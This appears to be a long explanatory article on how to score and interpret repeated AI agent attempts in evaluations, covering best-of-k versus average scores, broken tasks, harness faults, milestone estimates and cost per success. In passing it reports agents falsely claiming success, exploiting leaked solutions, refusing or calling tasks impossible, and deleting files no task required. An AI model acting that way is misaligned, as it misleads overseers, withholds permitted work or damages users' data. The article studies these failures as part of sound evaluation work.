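If the 2% comes entirely from false passes, the stricter rule removes nearly all the error they add to the score. If the agent really can do the task 10% of the time, the rule lowers its score from 65% to 26%. Evaluators often use best-of-ten to find such rare successes, so the rule is a poor choice for that purpose unless reading transcripts is impossible.

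Stricter rules discard even more passes. Sediqin and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on each of 87 professional tasks. It passed 24 at least once, but only 12 every time. The agent was unreliable on the other 12, but an honest pass on one attempt is still a success. The researchers also checked passes for unstable results, faulty scoring, answers without any calculation and false claims of success. Only 19 of 84 recorded passes met all four conditions, as did 76 of 180 on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks in a command-line environment. The rejected passes were not necessarily all false. On Terminal-Bench, instability was the main reason for rejection, and 68 of the 180 passes came from tasks where the result changed between runs.

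Repairing the task removes a leak for later tests, but someone has to run the agents again to confirm that the repair worked. In one SWE-Bench Pro task, Luo and colleagues blocked access to the solution in the version history and confirmed that the original exploit no longer worked. In one of seven new attempts, the agent found another copy of protected material elsewhere in the environment, so repeated attempts helped find a fault in the test in this case.

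An evaluator who lacks the resources for any of this can at least publish the number of passes for each task, which takes almost no extra work because the runs already contain this information. Readers can then see where a score depends on a single pass, as o1's score does on the puzzle noisy-crc.

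## What it shows when no model passes a hard task in ten attempts

Many hard tests include tasks that no model passes. In *Multi-step SWE*, for example, nine models with four attempts each left 38 of the 69 software projects unsolved. Such failures suggest that the models lack an ability the tasks require, which evaluators call a capability gap. A best-of-ten score of zero seems to be stronger evidence of a gap than a low average. A low average could just mean that an agent is unreliable, but an unreliable agent can still get full credit on best-of-ten by passing once in ten attempts.

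The argument works best when a family of tasks has several levels of difficulty. Suppose four models all pass the easy variants, which shows they can follow the instructions and use the tools, but none passes a hard variant in ten attempts. An unreliable agent with a 30% success rate would fail ten times in a row only about 3% of the time, and four such agents would all do so less than once in a million tests. The models must therefore lack something that only the hard variants require.

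US AISI and UK AISI reported a result of this kind in their December 2024 test of o1. One of UK AISI's tasks, Data Deduplication, asks the agent to write an efficient program that removes duplicates from a dataset. The task takes a human expert about six hours. o1, o1-preview and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempted it ten times each, and none of the 40 attempts reached the pass mark of 0.8. All four models regularly passed shorter software tasks.

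The models may well have been unable to do Data Deduplication, but the zero could also come from bad luck, a fault in the task, or a harness that held the models back. The task isn't ideal for telling these explanations apart. It has only one variant, so there was no easier version on which the models could show part of the skill. The institutes also published only its pass rates, so an attempt graded 0.79 looks the same as one that produced nothing.

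### How much ten failures rule out

An agent with a 10% success rate fails ten attempts in a row 35% of the time. To find the highest success rate that is still plausible after $n$ failures, evaluators usually take the rate $p$ at which $(1-p)^n$, the chance of $n$ independent failures, is only 5%:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

This is the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval.

| Attempts, all failed | Highest plausible success rate |
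|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Ten failures in ten attempts show that an agent isn't reliable at a task, but not that it can't do it. An agent that succeeds one time in five would fail all ten attempts in about 11% of tests. If all $n$ attempts fail and $n$ is more than about 30, the 95% upper confidence limit on the agent's success rate is close to $3/n$.

The British institute rated one of its security challenges, called my first pwnie, as suitable for a technical person with no security expertise. o1 failed all ten attempts, while the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet each passed one of ten, so o1 has a best-of-ten score of 0 and each Sonnet has 1. If all three models were equally good at this challenge and two of their 30 attempts passed, there would be a 44% chance that neither pass was o1's. o1 also solved harder challenges in the same part of the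 test, so there is little reason to think it lacked the ability to solve this one.

Pooling several tasks gives a much tighter limit. If an agent fails all ten attempts at each of twenty tasks, it has failed 200 times, and its average success rate over the twenty tasks is probably below 1.5%. The tasks don't have to be equally hard for this to hold, because uneven rates with the same average would make 200 failures even less likely. But the limit applies only to the average, which would be 1.25% if the agent had a 25% success rate on one task and zero on the other nineteen.

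None of the five models solved any of the 12 puzzles, out of the American institute's 40 security puzzles, that had taken the fastest human team two hours or more. o1 failed all 120 of its attempts at those 12, which puts an upper limit of about 2.5% on its average success rate on them. It solved 18 of the 28 quicker puzzles. This is close to the pattern that would support the capability argument, and it is much better evidence than ten failures on Data Deduplication. Even pooling all four models' attempts at Data Deduplication gives an upper limit of about 7% on their average success rate.

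Pooling can mislead if the evaluator picks the unsolved tasks after seeing the results. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, Nguyen (2026) tested a coding agent built on Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model, eight times on each of 128 issues from real software projects. The agent solved 10 issues every time, 35 sometimes and 83 never. Those 83 issues account for 664 failures, so the formula would put the agent's average success rate on them below 0.5%.

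Two modified versions of the agent, run alongside it, together made another 664 attempts at the same 83 issues, and ten of those attempts (1.5%) passed. Nguyen doesn't attribute these passes to the modifications, because an agent with a 10% success rate on an issue would fail it eight times in a row 43% of the time. The original agent might therefore have passed about as often if it had run again. One of the modified versions scored 4.1 points higher over all 128 issues, so it may have been slightly better, but the difference missed the significance level that Nguyen had set in advance. Tasks selected because the agent never passed them will include some on which it was unlucky, so it will tend to do better on them next time.

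Still, the modified agents solved only seven of the 83 issues. If they had a 10% chance of solving each issue on any attempt, we would expect them to solve about 47 at least once in eight further attempts at each. So their success rate on most of these issues must be well below 10%.

Lack of time doesn't explain the failures either. In 93% of the small model's failed runs on Nguyen's workstation, the agent submitted a change that the tests rejected, and it ran out of time in only 0.4%. On 26 issues that both the small model and a larger Gemma model attempted, the small model had six attempts per issue and the larger one had four. The larger model solved 11 issues, including all 5 that the small one solved. At least six issues were therefore solvable, but the small model failed them every time, which is fairly good evidence of a gap between the models.

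### Tasks that reject correct work

Nguyen also checked that each project's own fix passed the tests and that an empty submission failed. This shows that the scorer accepts at least one correct solution, but not that the instructions give an agent enough information to write one. If they don't, every model may fail every attempt.

Faults like this are common among the tasks that models fail. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the 138 (about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark) had tests that reject correct solutions. The best model at the time scored 80.9%, so faulty tests could have caused most of its failures. Their actual share was probably smaller, because models sometimes solved these problems.

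Broken tasks make up a growing share of the unsolved ones as models improve. Suppose a test has 100 tasks and five are broken. Broken tasks account for a tenth of the best model's failures when it fails 50 tasks, and half when it fails ten. Unsolved tasks are therefore the weakest evidence of a capability gap on tests that models have nearly mastered, unless someone has checked those tasks for faults.

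Testing more models doesn't solve this problem, because all of them usually fail a broken task. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which the agent had to extend a program to list the applications installed on a Mac. A hidden test included an application whose name the program couldn't read. The test expected the name "Sample", taken from the folder Sample.app without its ending, but the instructions didn't mention removing the ending. Agents returned "Sample.app" or an error text, and none of the model setups solved the task. After the researchers added the missing rule, all five systems solved it.

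The same thing happened with other tasks. Dan and colleagues give figures for 27 tasks whose instructions they repaired. Every earlier setup had failed 18 of them, and all the frontier systems now solve 15. Ten attempts per model on the original versions would have produced only zeros and led to a false conclusion about what the models could do.

A scorer can reject an attempt because the agent was thorough. In another task, every correct solution also updates a certain settings file. The hidden tests changed the same file, and when the two changes clashed, the old scorer couldn't install its tests and failed the attempt. An agent that ignored the file would not have triggered this fault. Across the benchmark, it caused 44 failed attempts by Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 combined.

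Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, or 66%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* had estimated in July 2026 that about 30% of the tasks were broken. The larger figure also counts tasks that were too easy, for instance because the instructions gave away the solution, and many that needed only small changes to their grading files. After the repairs, each of the 642 remaining tasks was solved by at least one frontier model, so the earlier failures on those tasks are not evidence of something that no current model can do.

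### Faults in the setup that recur on every attempt

An agent can also fail a sound task for reasons that have little to do with its ability. It may refuse the task, format its answer badly, or give up with most of its budget left. Evaluators call such a failure spurious if a small change to the prompt, tools or training would remove it and would also work on other tasks. Real bottlenecks, such as misunderstanding a technical concept or failing to use something read earlier, have no such obvious fix. Elicitation is the work of adapting prompts, tools and budget so that a test shows what a model can do, and much of it is finding and removing spurious failures.

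It isn't always clear whether a failure is spurious or real, because a change that helps on one task may hurt on another. An agent that checks every step makes fewer mistakes, but it may run out of budget on a long task. Evaluators therefore usually adjust a harness on a separate set of practice tasks, to avoid tailoring it to the tasks they will report on.

The UK's AISI looked for spurious failures in 6,390 transcripts from nine unnamed models, each of which made ten attempts at each of 71 security challenges. One model refused to engage in at least 30% of its attempts, often submitting its refusal as an answer. AISI concluded that it couldn't say whether this model could solve tasks it hadn't attempted. A table of best-of-ten scores would have shown those tasks as zeros, the same as tasks the model had tried and failed.

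AISI also examined ten challenges that no model had solved. The model that often refused hardly used the command line or Python on seven of them. Three other models spent between 20% and 60% of their messages claiming that the task was impossible, asking for more information or telling the user what to do. But one of the newest models did almost none of this and still failed all ten challenges. Its failures are therefore better evidence of a real gap in ability, assuming the challenges were sound.

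Random faults in some attempts don't lower a best-of-ten score if another attempt succeeds, but a fault that affects every attempt can. Ten attempts with the same model, prompt and tools can all repeat one mistake, and the evaluator then learns little more from them than from a single attempt.

Suppose that before the test there is a 10% chance that the model lacks the ability, a 10% chance that the harness makes the task impossible, and an 80% chance that the model can do the task 30% of the time. After ten failures, the chance that the model was just unlucky falls from 80% to 10%, while the chances of a missing ability and a faulty harness each rise to 45%. More attempts in the same harness would make bad luck a less likely explanation, but distinguishing a missing ability from a faulty harness would require trying a different harness or reading the transcripts.

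How much the harness matters depends on the model. Dan and colleagues ran Inkling, an open-weight model, in three harnesses on the 51 hardest tasks of their repaired test. It solved 21, 29 and 32 of them. The scores of two other open-weight models varied by at most four tasks. Each model attempted a task only once per harness, so some of these differences are due to chance. But an evaluator who ran Inkling only in the weakest harness could easily have mistaken some of the failures for limits of the model.

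Time and token limits affect every attempt too. In 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* described tests with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under this cap, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the cap.

The same explanation may apply to some of the 12 hard puzzles that o1 never solved. Each attempt was limited to 100 messages, and o1 was still solving additional puzzles late in its attempts, when the other models had levelled off. US AISI and UK AISI acknowledge that they spent far less on each task than a human expert would cost, so the results may understate what the models could do. For the British security challenges, UK AISI used only one type of harness and said it couldn't assess the upper limit of o1's capabilities.

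### Results that change with a new version

Even strong evidence that models can't do a task may not hold for long. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported results on two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks, here without active defenders, that an agent must take over in a long series of steps. The first range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a human about 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

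When a task requires several skills, a failure on the whole task doesn't show which one was missing. Mythos Preview couldn't complete the second range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial control systems. AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking such systems, because it had become stuck in the parts of the range that involved ordinary office IT.

In May, about a month after the April results, AISI tested a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview. It completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, so the zero in April was not a lasting limit of the model.

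It isn't certain how much the model had improved. If the April version was equally good and also had ten attempts at Cooling Tower, three passes between the two versions would all come from the newer one about one time in ten. The better result on The Last Ones makes an improvement more likely, but the April version may already have had a small chance of completing Cooling Tower.

Over longer periods, success rates can change by more than luck can explain. AISI has a group of expert-level security challenges that no model could complete before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of its attempts. A claim that models can't do a task should therefore give the date and each model's exact version.

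### Evidence that strengthens the case for a gap

The best way to guard against broken tasks is to have a person solve each one from the same instructions. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan and colleagues gave each repaired instruction to a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution. They kept the repair only if that engineer's solution passed the hidden tests. This work is slow, and their 23 engineers spent 404 hours on the review.

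Human results are less useful if the task has changed since. Human teams solved the Cybench puzzles during competitions, but US AISI later moved the puzzles to its own software and fixed bugs in some of them. A mistake in that work could have made a puzzle harder for the models than it was for people. It is unclear whether anyone had completed Data Deduplication under test conditions, because the British institute took most of its completion times from METR's human runs but used expert estimates where METR had none.

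If no human has attempted a task, a pass by another model can also show that the task is solvable. The larger Gemma model's passes in Nguyen's experiment show that those issues could be solved, as long as the passes were genuine. Failure on a task that no model or person has solved is much weaker evidence of a model's limits, because the task may be impossible.

The transcripts can then narrow down the cause. If the agent works competently up to the same difficult step in all ten attempts, then fails there, it probably lacks something that the step needs. Ten refusals, or ten correct answers in the wrong format, suggest a problem with the setup. UK AISI said that it hadn't inspected every attempt at its tasks of up to four hours, and that formatting errors may have caused some of the failures. Data Deduplication takes longer than that, but the published results don't include a reason for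 its failed attempts.

Before Mythos Preview, no model had completed The Last Ones. All earlier models would therefore have had a best-of-ten score of zero, but they differed in the average number of steps they completed. A model that gets through most of a task probably has a better chance of finishing than one that fails near the start, although one remaining step can be harder than all the others together.

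### Estimating success rates from parts of a task

If a task has steps in a fixed order, evaluators can use partial progress to estimate success rates too low to observe directly. Suppose a task has four steps and the agent has a 30% chance of completing each one. Its success rate on the whole task is $0.3^4$, or 0.8%, so it would fail all ten attempts in 92% of tests.

The milestone method tests each step separately. For each step, the evaluator runs the agent ten times, starting with all the earlier steps complete. In the example, the agent would pass every step at least once in 89% of tests. The evaluator could then multiply the four observed pass rates to estimate the success rate on the whole task. If the steps are about equally long, these 40 short attempts take no more computation than ten full ones.

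Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind used this method in 2024 to test whether models could carry out tasks relevant to spreading and sustaining themselves without human help. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) re-examines their results on "Implement paper", a task with four milestones. The models Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra both failed all ten attempts at every milestone. Phuong and colleagues reported that the probability of completing the whole task in one attempt was below one in 2,700.

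The upper limit of one in 2,700 is far below the 26% that ten failed attempts at the whole task would have given, because it comes from multiplying four uncertain milestone estimates. Phuong and colleagues used a uniform prior for each milestone, which gives a mean estimate of 1/12 after ten failures. The product of four such estimates is about one in 20,700, and one in 2,700 is the upper end of the credible interval around it.

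Multiplying across milestones is reliable only if the uncertainty about each milestone is independent of the uncertainty about the others. A faulty harness or refusals by the models could explain all 40 failures. If there is a 5% chance of such a fault, and the agent would complete the whole task half the time without it, the expected success rate in a repaired harness would be at least 2.5%, almost 70 times the reported limit.

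*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* raises the further problem that the prepared states may not resemble the ones an agent would reach by itself. An expert may leave tidy notes and working code where the agent would have left a mess, which makes the next step too easy. Or the expert's approach may be hard for the agent to continue.

The paper also cites a finding by Højmark and colleagues (2024) that milestone estimates can be too low when a task has several possible solutions. If an agent succeeds 1% of the time by the prescribed steps and 4% of the time in some other way, its success rate is 5%, but the milestone estimate covers only the 1%. The method works much better for tasks in which each step needs the result of the one before than for open-ended work like building a website.

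A limit of one in 2,700, even if correct, applies only to a single attempt. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* notes that Phuong and colleagues gave no guarantee for a series of attempts. An agent with exactly that success rate would have a 0.4% chance of passing at least once in ten independent attempts, but a 31% chance in a thousand. Whether this difference matters depends on how many attempts someone can make.

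When an agent never completed a milestone, Phuong and colleagues used another method called expert best-of-N. At each step, the model proposes several possible next actions. The evaluator sorts them by the probability the model gave them, and a human expert picks the first one that would make progress. The further down the list that action is, the more help the agent has received. The method measures this help in bits and converts the total into an estimated success rate, which halves with each bit.

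Even choosing the first action on the list counts as one bit of help. If an agent needs ten actions and proposes the right one first every time, its estimated success rate is at most $1/2^{10}$, or 0.1%, although it might complete the task almost every time without the expert. Adding a trivial final step, such as printing a short message, would halve the estimate again but hardly change the true success rate. An easy task with many steps can need as many bits as a hard task with few, so no formula can convert the number of bits into a reliable success rate. The expert's choices still help find the points where the model never proposed a workable action.

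## Comparing scores when attempts cost time and money

In the American institute's December 2024 test on 40 security puzzles, the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a best-of-ten score of 35.0% and o1 had an average score of 34.5%. Sonnet's score allows ten attempts at each puzzle, while o1's is the score to expect from one attempt. Best-of-ten can use up to ten times the budget of a single attempt, so the comparison reflects a difference in budget as well as any difference between the models, and the similar scores don't show that the models are equally good.

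Comparing one attempt by o1 with ten by Sonnet could still be fair if they cost the same. US AISI and UK AISI acknowledge that their tests mostly did not control for cost. They gave every model the same number of attempts and messages. They also warn that a sound comparison for a particular use often has to account for cost, because a user can often get better results by calling the model more times.

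### Equal attempts and equal budgets

Suppose one model costs $1 per attempt and succeeds in 10% of attempts at each task, while another costs $10 per attempt and succeeds in 50%.

| Comparison | Cheap model | Costly model |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt each | 10% for $1 | 50% for $10 |
| Ten attempts each | 65% for $10 | 99.9% for $100 |
| $10 each | 65% with ten attempts | 50% with one attempt |

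The more expensive model scores much higher when both models get the same number of attempts, but the cheaper one scores higher when both get the same budget.

The cheap model wins on the assumption that the user can tell at no cost which attempt passed. If checking an attempt costs $2, $12 pays for one checked attempt by the costly model or four by the cheap one, and the cheap model's chance of passing at least once falls to 34%. The cheap model's successes also have to be spread across the tasks, because extra attempts add little if it passes the same few tasks every time.

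For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine agent benchmarks, at a total cost of about $40,000. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of data analysis tasks, GPT-5 scored 30% and o4-mini scored 27%, but five attempts by o4-mini would cost about as much as one by GPT-5. Depending on how its successes are spread across tasks, o4-mini's expected best-of-five score could be anywhere from 27% to 79%. The published averages therefore don't show which model is better value for someone who can check the results.

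Extra attempts can also make an agent's design look better than it is. In *AI Agents That Matter* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues re-ran three elaborate coding agents on the HumanEval programming problems, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. These agents debug their code, reflect on their mistakes or explore several solutions. The researchers compared them with a simple method that calls the model up to five times, at a slightly higher temperature each time, until the code passes the example tests supplied with the problem. The simple method was about as accurate as the best of the elaborate agents. Two of those agents cost over 50% more than the simple method, and the third cost over 50 times as much. Elaborate designs may well help on harder tasks, but designers of a new agent that makes many calls per task need to compare it with plain retries at the same cost to tell whether the design or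 the extra calls produced the gain.

Evaluators also have to decide how to measure cost. Dollars matter most to someone choosing a product, but prices change. The price of OpenAI's o3 fell by 80% after its release, so the same money would later have paid for five times as many attempts. Token counts are more stable, but a token from one model can cost far more than a token from another. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Claude Opus 4.1 was among the best for its token use on three of eight benchmarks, but for its dollar cost on only one.

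### Ten short attempts or one long one

A user with a fixed budget can also choose between ten short attempts and one attempt ten times as long. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of finishing a task in any ten minutes of work, no matter how long it has already worked. Ten attempts of ten minutes and one attempt of 100 minutes then have the same 65% chance of success.

Several short attempts do better than one long attempt if the agent's chance of finishing falls as an attempt goes on, for example because it keeps building on a bad first move. A long attempt does better if the chance rises because the agent can use what it has already worked out. If a task takes at least an hour of work, no number of ten-minute attempts will complete it.

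METR's RE-Bench (2024) compared AI agents with human experts on machine learning research by dividing a fixed total time into several attempts and counting only the best one. The agents outperformed the experts when the total time was short but did worse when it was long.

The American institute's test of o1 includes a chart of the average score by number of messages. The original attempts allowed up to 100 messages, and for each lower limit the institute counted only those that had succeeded by that point. Within a few messages, o1 did no better than the most efficient of the other models, but its score kept rising after theirs had largely levelled off. A much lower limit would therefore have hidden some of o1's advantage, and a higher one might have increased it.

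The curve for a whole test flattens once only hard puzzles remain, as best-of-k curves do, so the flattening doesn't by itself show that the other models should have started again. Separate attempts at the same task are better evidence, since they show whether a fresh start succeeds where an earlier attempt failed.

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, has evidence of both kinds. Government institutes ran two unnamed open models on the 40 Cybench puzzles and on Intercode, a set of 79 easier security tasks. Each model had ten attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The institutes repeated some tests with a limit of 5 million tokens.

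Both models reached diminishing returns before 1 million tokens. Doubling the token limit brought almost no improvement, even though Model E had run out of tokens in about 81% of its failures on Cybench. Repetition may explain this. The transcripts show that in 55% of its attempts, Model E at some point repeated nearly the same reasoning from one step to the next.

Starting new attempts would have been a better use of the tokens, at least on Intercode. Model E passed some attempts and failed others on 39 of the 79 tasks, and Model F did so on 45. Even with a limit of 125,000 tokens per attempt, Model F would have passed more than half of its Intercode attempts. One full allowance of 2.5 million tokens would be enough for 20 attempts of that length.

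Failed attempts in the exercise also used far more messages than successful ones, averaging 133 compared with 28 in the standard setup. Evaluators and users can therefore save most of the cost by stopping unpromising attempts early, as long as late successes are rare.

These results may not hold for stronger models. GPT-5.5, for example, needed more than 2.5 million tokens to pass one of UK AISI's longest security tasks reliably. But working longer within an attempt doesn't reliably help. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* compared lower and higher reasoning effort in 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark, and higher effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21.

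In the joint exercise, the institutes also examined how many attempts an evaluator needs. The uncertainty in the average score fell over the first five attempts and levelled off over the next five. This is roughly as expected, because going from five attempts to ten reduces the noise from attempts by only about 30%. An evaluator who only wants an average could stop at five and spend the money saved on more tasks. Because so many tasks had mixed results, the institutes suggest considering pass@k in future exercises.

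### Open mathematics problems on a budget of $300

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five models on 68 mathematical conjectures that were unsolved in August 2026. Models had to write each proof or disproof in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step, so a false pass is very unlikely and any user could recognise a success as reliably as the evaluators.

Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the other four models solved none.

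Adamczewski and Bloom made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varying setups. Astra solved five conjectures across all attempts, which together cost more than $220,000.

| Conjecture | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

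Astra's benchmark score is still 2 of 68, or 3%. Comparing its 5 of 68 with another model's 0 of 68 would be unfair, because the other models had only one attempt each and a much smaller budget.

But the repeated attempts make the benchmark result more convincing. If Astra and one of the other models were equally good and solved two conjectures between them, both solutions would be Astra's about a quarter of the time, so 2 against 0 is weak evidence on its own. In the repeated attempts, Astra solved the same two conjectures every time, always for less than $300. A model with similar success rates on those conjectures would be very unlikely to fail both, as each of the other four did.

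The costs also show what would have happened if someone had split the $300 into two attempts of $150. Three of the six solutions to conjecture 74 cost $150 or less, so two attempts would have solved it about 75% of the time, instead of almost always. None of the four solutions to conjecture 126 cost less than $154, so the shorter attempts would have solved it rarely, if ever. Every solution to the other three conjectures cost more than $300, so even ten attempts at the benchmark's limit might not have solved them.

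This calculation is rough because the agent could see how much of its budget remained, and might have worked faster with a smaller one. Adamczewski and Bloom had a related problem because OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices. They metered its spending at the prices of an older model, which turned out to be about half as high. They corrected for this by counting only solutions that cost $300 or less at the real prices. That excluded the $405 solution to conjecture 1, which came from the benchmark run itself. But when Astra had really spent $300, its budget tool showed about $140 left, and it might have planned its work differently if the tool had shown the correct amount.

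The benchmark's results page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), shows that 17 of the 68 conjectures had solutions from any source by October 29. Many came from the more than 700 proofs OpenAI released that month. Epoch AI lists such outside solutions separately from the models' scores. They show that a problem can be solved, but calculating a success rate or comparing costs fairly would also require knowing how many attempts failed and how much they cost. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that "successes are announced and failures are not."

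### Cost per success

An evaluator can also combine cost and success rate in one number. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, divide the average cost of an attempt, $C$, by the success rate, $p$:

$$\text{expected cost per success}=\frac{C}{p}$$

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, an agent needs $1/p$ attempts on average to get its first success. In the earlier example, the cheap model costs $10 per success and the costly one $20. If checking each attempt costs another $2, these costs rise to $30 and $24, and the costly model becomes the better buy.

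Cost per success doesn't depend on how many attempts the user allows. A user who runs the cheap model until it succeeds, but gives up after ten failures, spends $6.51 per task on average and succeeds 65.1% of the time, which is again $10 per success.

Cost per success is also a strict test for methods that use several calls per answer. Taking a majority vote among three answers triples the cost, so it must triple the success rate to keep the cost per success the same. Erol and colleagues found that votes among three or four answers brought no saving on any of their six sets of questions.

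Two models with the same cost per success can carry very different risks. A model that charges $1 per attempt and succeeds 1% of the time costs $100 per success on average, the same as one that charges $100 per attempt and always succeeds. After spending $100, a user of the first model still has a 37% chance of having no solution.

When $p$ is zero, the cost per success is infinite. Erol and colleagues avoid infinite averages by assuming that a human expert can solve each problem, and they use the cheaper of the model and the expert. This requires the user to know in advance which problems to give to the expert. In practice, the user would probably pay for several failed attempts before finding out.

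An estimate from few successes is also very uncertain. For Astra, Adamczewski and Bloom divide $300 by the 3% success rate and get roughly $10,000 per solved conjecture. With two successes in 68 attempts, a 95% interval for the cost on similar problems runs from about $3,000 to $84,000. Claude Fable 5.1 had no successes in 68 attempts, but its cost could still be lower than Astra's estimate. That result is compatible with an average success rate of up to 4.3%, which would put the cost at about $7,000 or more.

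The biggest problem with the $10,000 figure is that it hides the differences between conjectures. Another $10,000 is unlikely to buy another solution, because the easiest conjectures are already solved. Adamczewski and Bloom put the cost of the benchmark run at roughly $20,000, but that assumes the intended limit. At Astra's real prices, its failed attempts cost $545 to $572 each, so the run must have cost about $37,000. It produced three solutions, including the one that was over the limit, at about $12,000 each. The further attempts cost more than $180,000 and solved only two more conjectures, at over $90,000 each. Astra made 172 attempts in total on 56 of the conjectures that remained unsolved.

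## Which score to report for which purpose

An evaluator who runs an agent ten times on every task can compute the average, best-of-ten and all-of-ten scores from the same results. The score to report first depends on the claim it has to support, and mostly on what happens after an attempt fails.

### Misuse by someone who can check and retry

US AISI and UK AISI tested o1 on security tasks because malicious actors could use the same skills. An attacker looking for a flaw in a program can often install a copy, run the agent on it many times and see at once whether an exploit works. The attacker loses only time and money on failed attempts. If the agent succeeds on 5% of attempts, the attacker has a 40% chance of getting a working exploit within ten, so an average score of 5% would understate the risk.

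The institutes made this case for best-of-ten only for tasks where a user can check the result efficiently. On some of these tasks, they also let the agent continue after a wrong submission until it found the right answer or ran out of time. The 40 security puzzles seem to be among them, since an attempt failed only when the agent reached 100 messages without submitting the hidden text. Even o1's average score on the puzzles may therefore include attempts that succeeded after a wrong submission.

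When results are slow to check, the best-of-ten score overstates what the user gets. Someone with ten procedures for a laboratory experiment, one of which works, may need months to find out which one. If they have time to try only one and pick it at random, their chance of success is the average score.

A best-of-ten score also doesn't show how many attempts failed for each success. Evaluators choose ten attempts to fit their budget, but an attacker may be able to afford a thousand or only three.

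### When a failed attempt does harm or gets noticed

An attacker on a live network may not get a second try, because a failed attempt can alert the defenders. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and each failure has a probability $d$ of getting the attacker shut out for good. The chance of success within $k$ attempts is then

$$p\,\frac{1-r^k}{1-r},\qquad r=(1-p)(1-d)$$

where $r$ is the chance that an attempt fails without anyone noticing. For an agent with a 10% success rate and up to ten attempts, the result is 65% if nobody ever notices, 34% if defenders notice one failure in five, and 18% if they notice half. If they notice every failure, it is 10%, which is the average score. The average and best-of-ten are the two ends of this range, and an evaluator who can make a rough guess at $d$ can say where between them the real risk lies.

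By the same reasoning, the average is the better main score to report when failed attempts do damage, such as wrong payments or broken databases. A user who runs this agent until it succeeds, up to ten times, succeeds on 65% of tasks but gets nearly six failed attempts per task.

However, the average gives all failures the same weight. In APEX-Agents, the test of office work in banking, consulting and law, Vidgen and colleagues also counted how often agents deleted files, which no task required. Agents did this in only 36 of 30,720 attempts, but GPT-5.2 was responsible for 21 of those, in 3,840 attempts. At that rate, it would have about a 5% chance of at least one unwanted deletion in ten attempts at a task. GPT-5.2 also had the highest best-of-eight score of the models they tested. Neither that score nor its average reflects the deletions, so an evaluator needs to report harmful failures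 separately.

### A service that must work every time

Wattamwar, Anandani and Kakirwar (2026), in *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)*, propose a common interface for testing agents built with different software. They call pass@k (best-of-k) "dangerously misleading" for agents in production, which have to work unsupervised and on the first attempt. They argue that pass^k (all-of-k) is the right measure for these agents. In their example, an agent scores 97% on best-of-three and about 34% on all-of-three.

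They attribute these figures to empirical testing, but the formulas give exactly the same figures for an agent with a 70% success rate on every task. Real agents always pass some tasks and never pass others, which narrows the gap between the two scores. In *ShellBench*, for example, the scores were 61.2% and 28.2%. If the success rate on every task had equaled the average, they would have been 83% and 9%.

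The charge that best-of-k scores mislead is fair for an agent that answers customers or moves money with nobody checking. It is less fair when retries are part of the service. A company might run a coding agent several times and use the first result that passes a thorough set of tests, or run a mathematical agent until a proof checker accepts its proof. If the check is reliable and failures do no harm, the best-of-k score is close to the success rate that users see. The most direct way to measure that rate for a particular product is to run the whole system as users would, including the retries and the check, and report its average.

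The average measures first-attempt success directly, so it suits that purpose better than all-of-k. If a service handles a thousand different requests once each, the expected number of failures depends only on the average, however the failures are spread across the tasks. All-of-k matters when the same task comes back, such as a reconciliation that an accounts department does every month. A high all-of-k score then means that the department can hand over many of its tasks and expect the agent to keep doing them correctly.

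But ten passes in ten attempts are weak evidence that a service will work every time. They are compatible with a success rate as low as 74%, by the same calculation that makes ten failures compatible with a rate of 26%. Showing that the rate on one task is at least 99% takes 299 passes in a row. Even at 99%, a task that runs every night has a 97% chance of failing at least once in a year. To support a claim of reliability, an evaluator should report the lower limit on the success rate along with all-of-k, and concentrate the attempts on the tasks that matter most.

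An all-of-k score also doesn't show what the agent could do with a little help, because a task it passes in nine of ten attempts counts the same as one it never passes.

### Ruling out a dangerous capability

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which consists of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, published a guide for outside evaluators in July 2026. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* suggests reporting mean accuracy for typical performance and worst-case statistics for risk assessment. For a dangerous capability, the worst case for the public is the agent's best attempt. The average is a poor choice here because an average success rate of 0.5% can look like zero, even though someone who makes a few hundred attempts would probably succeed.

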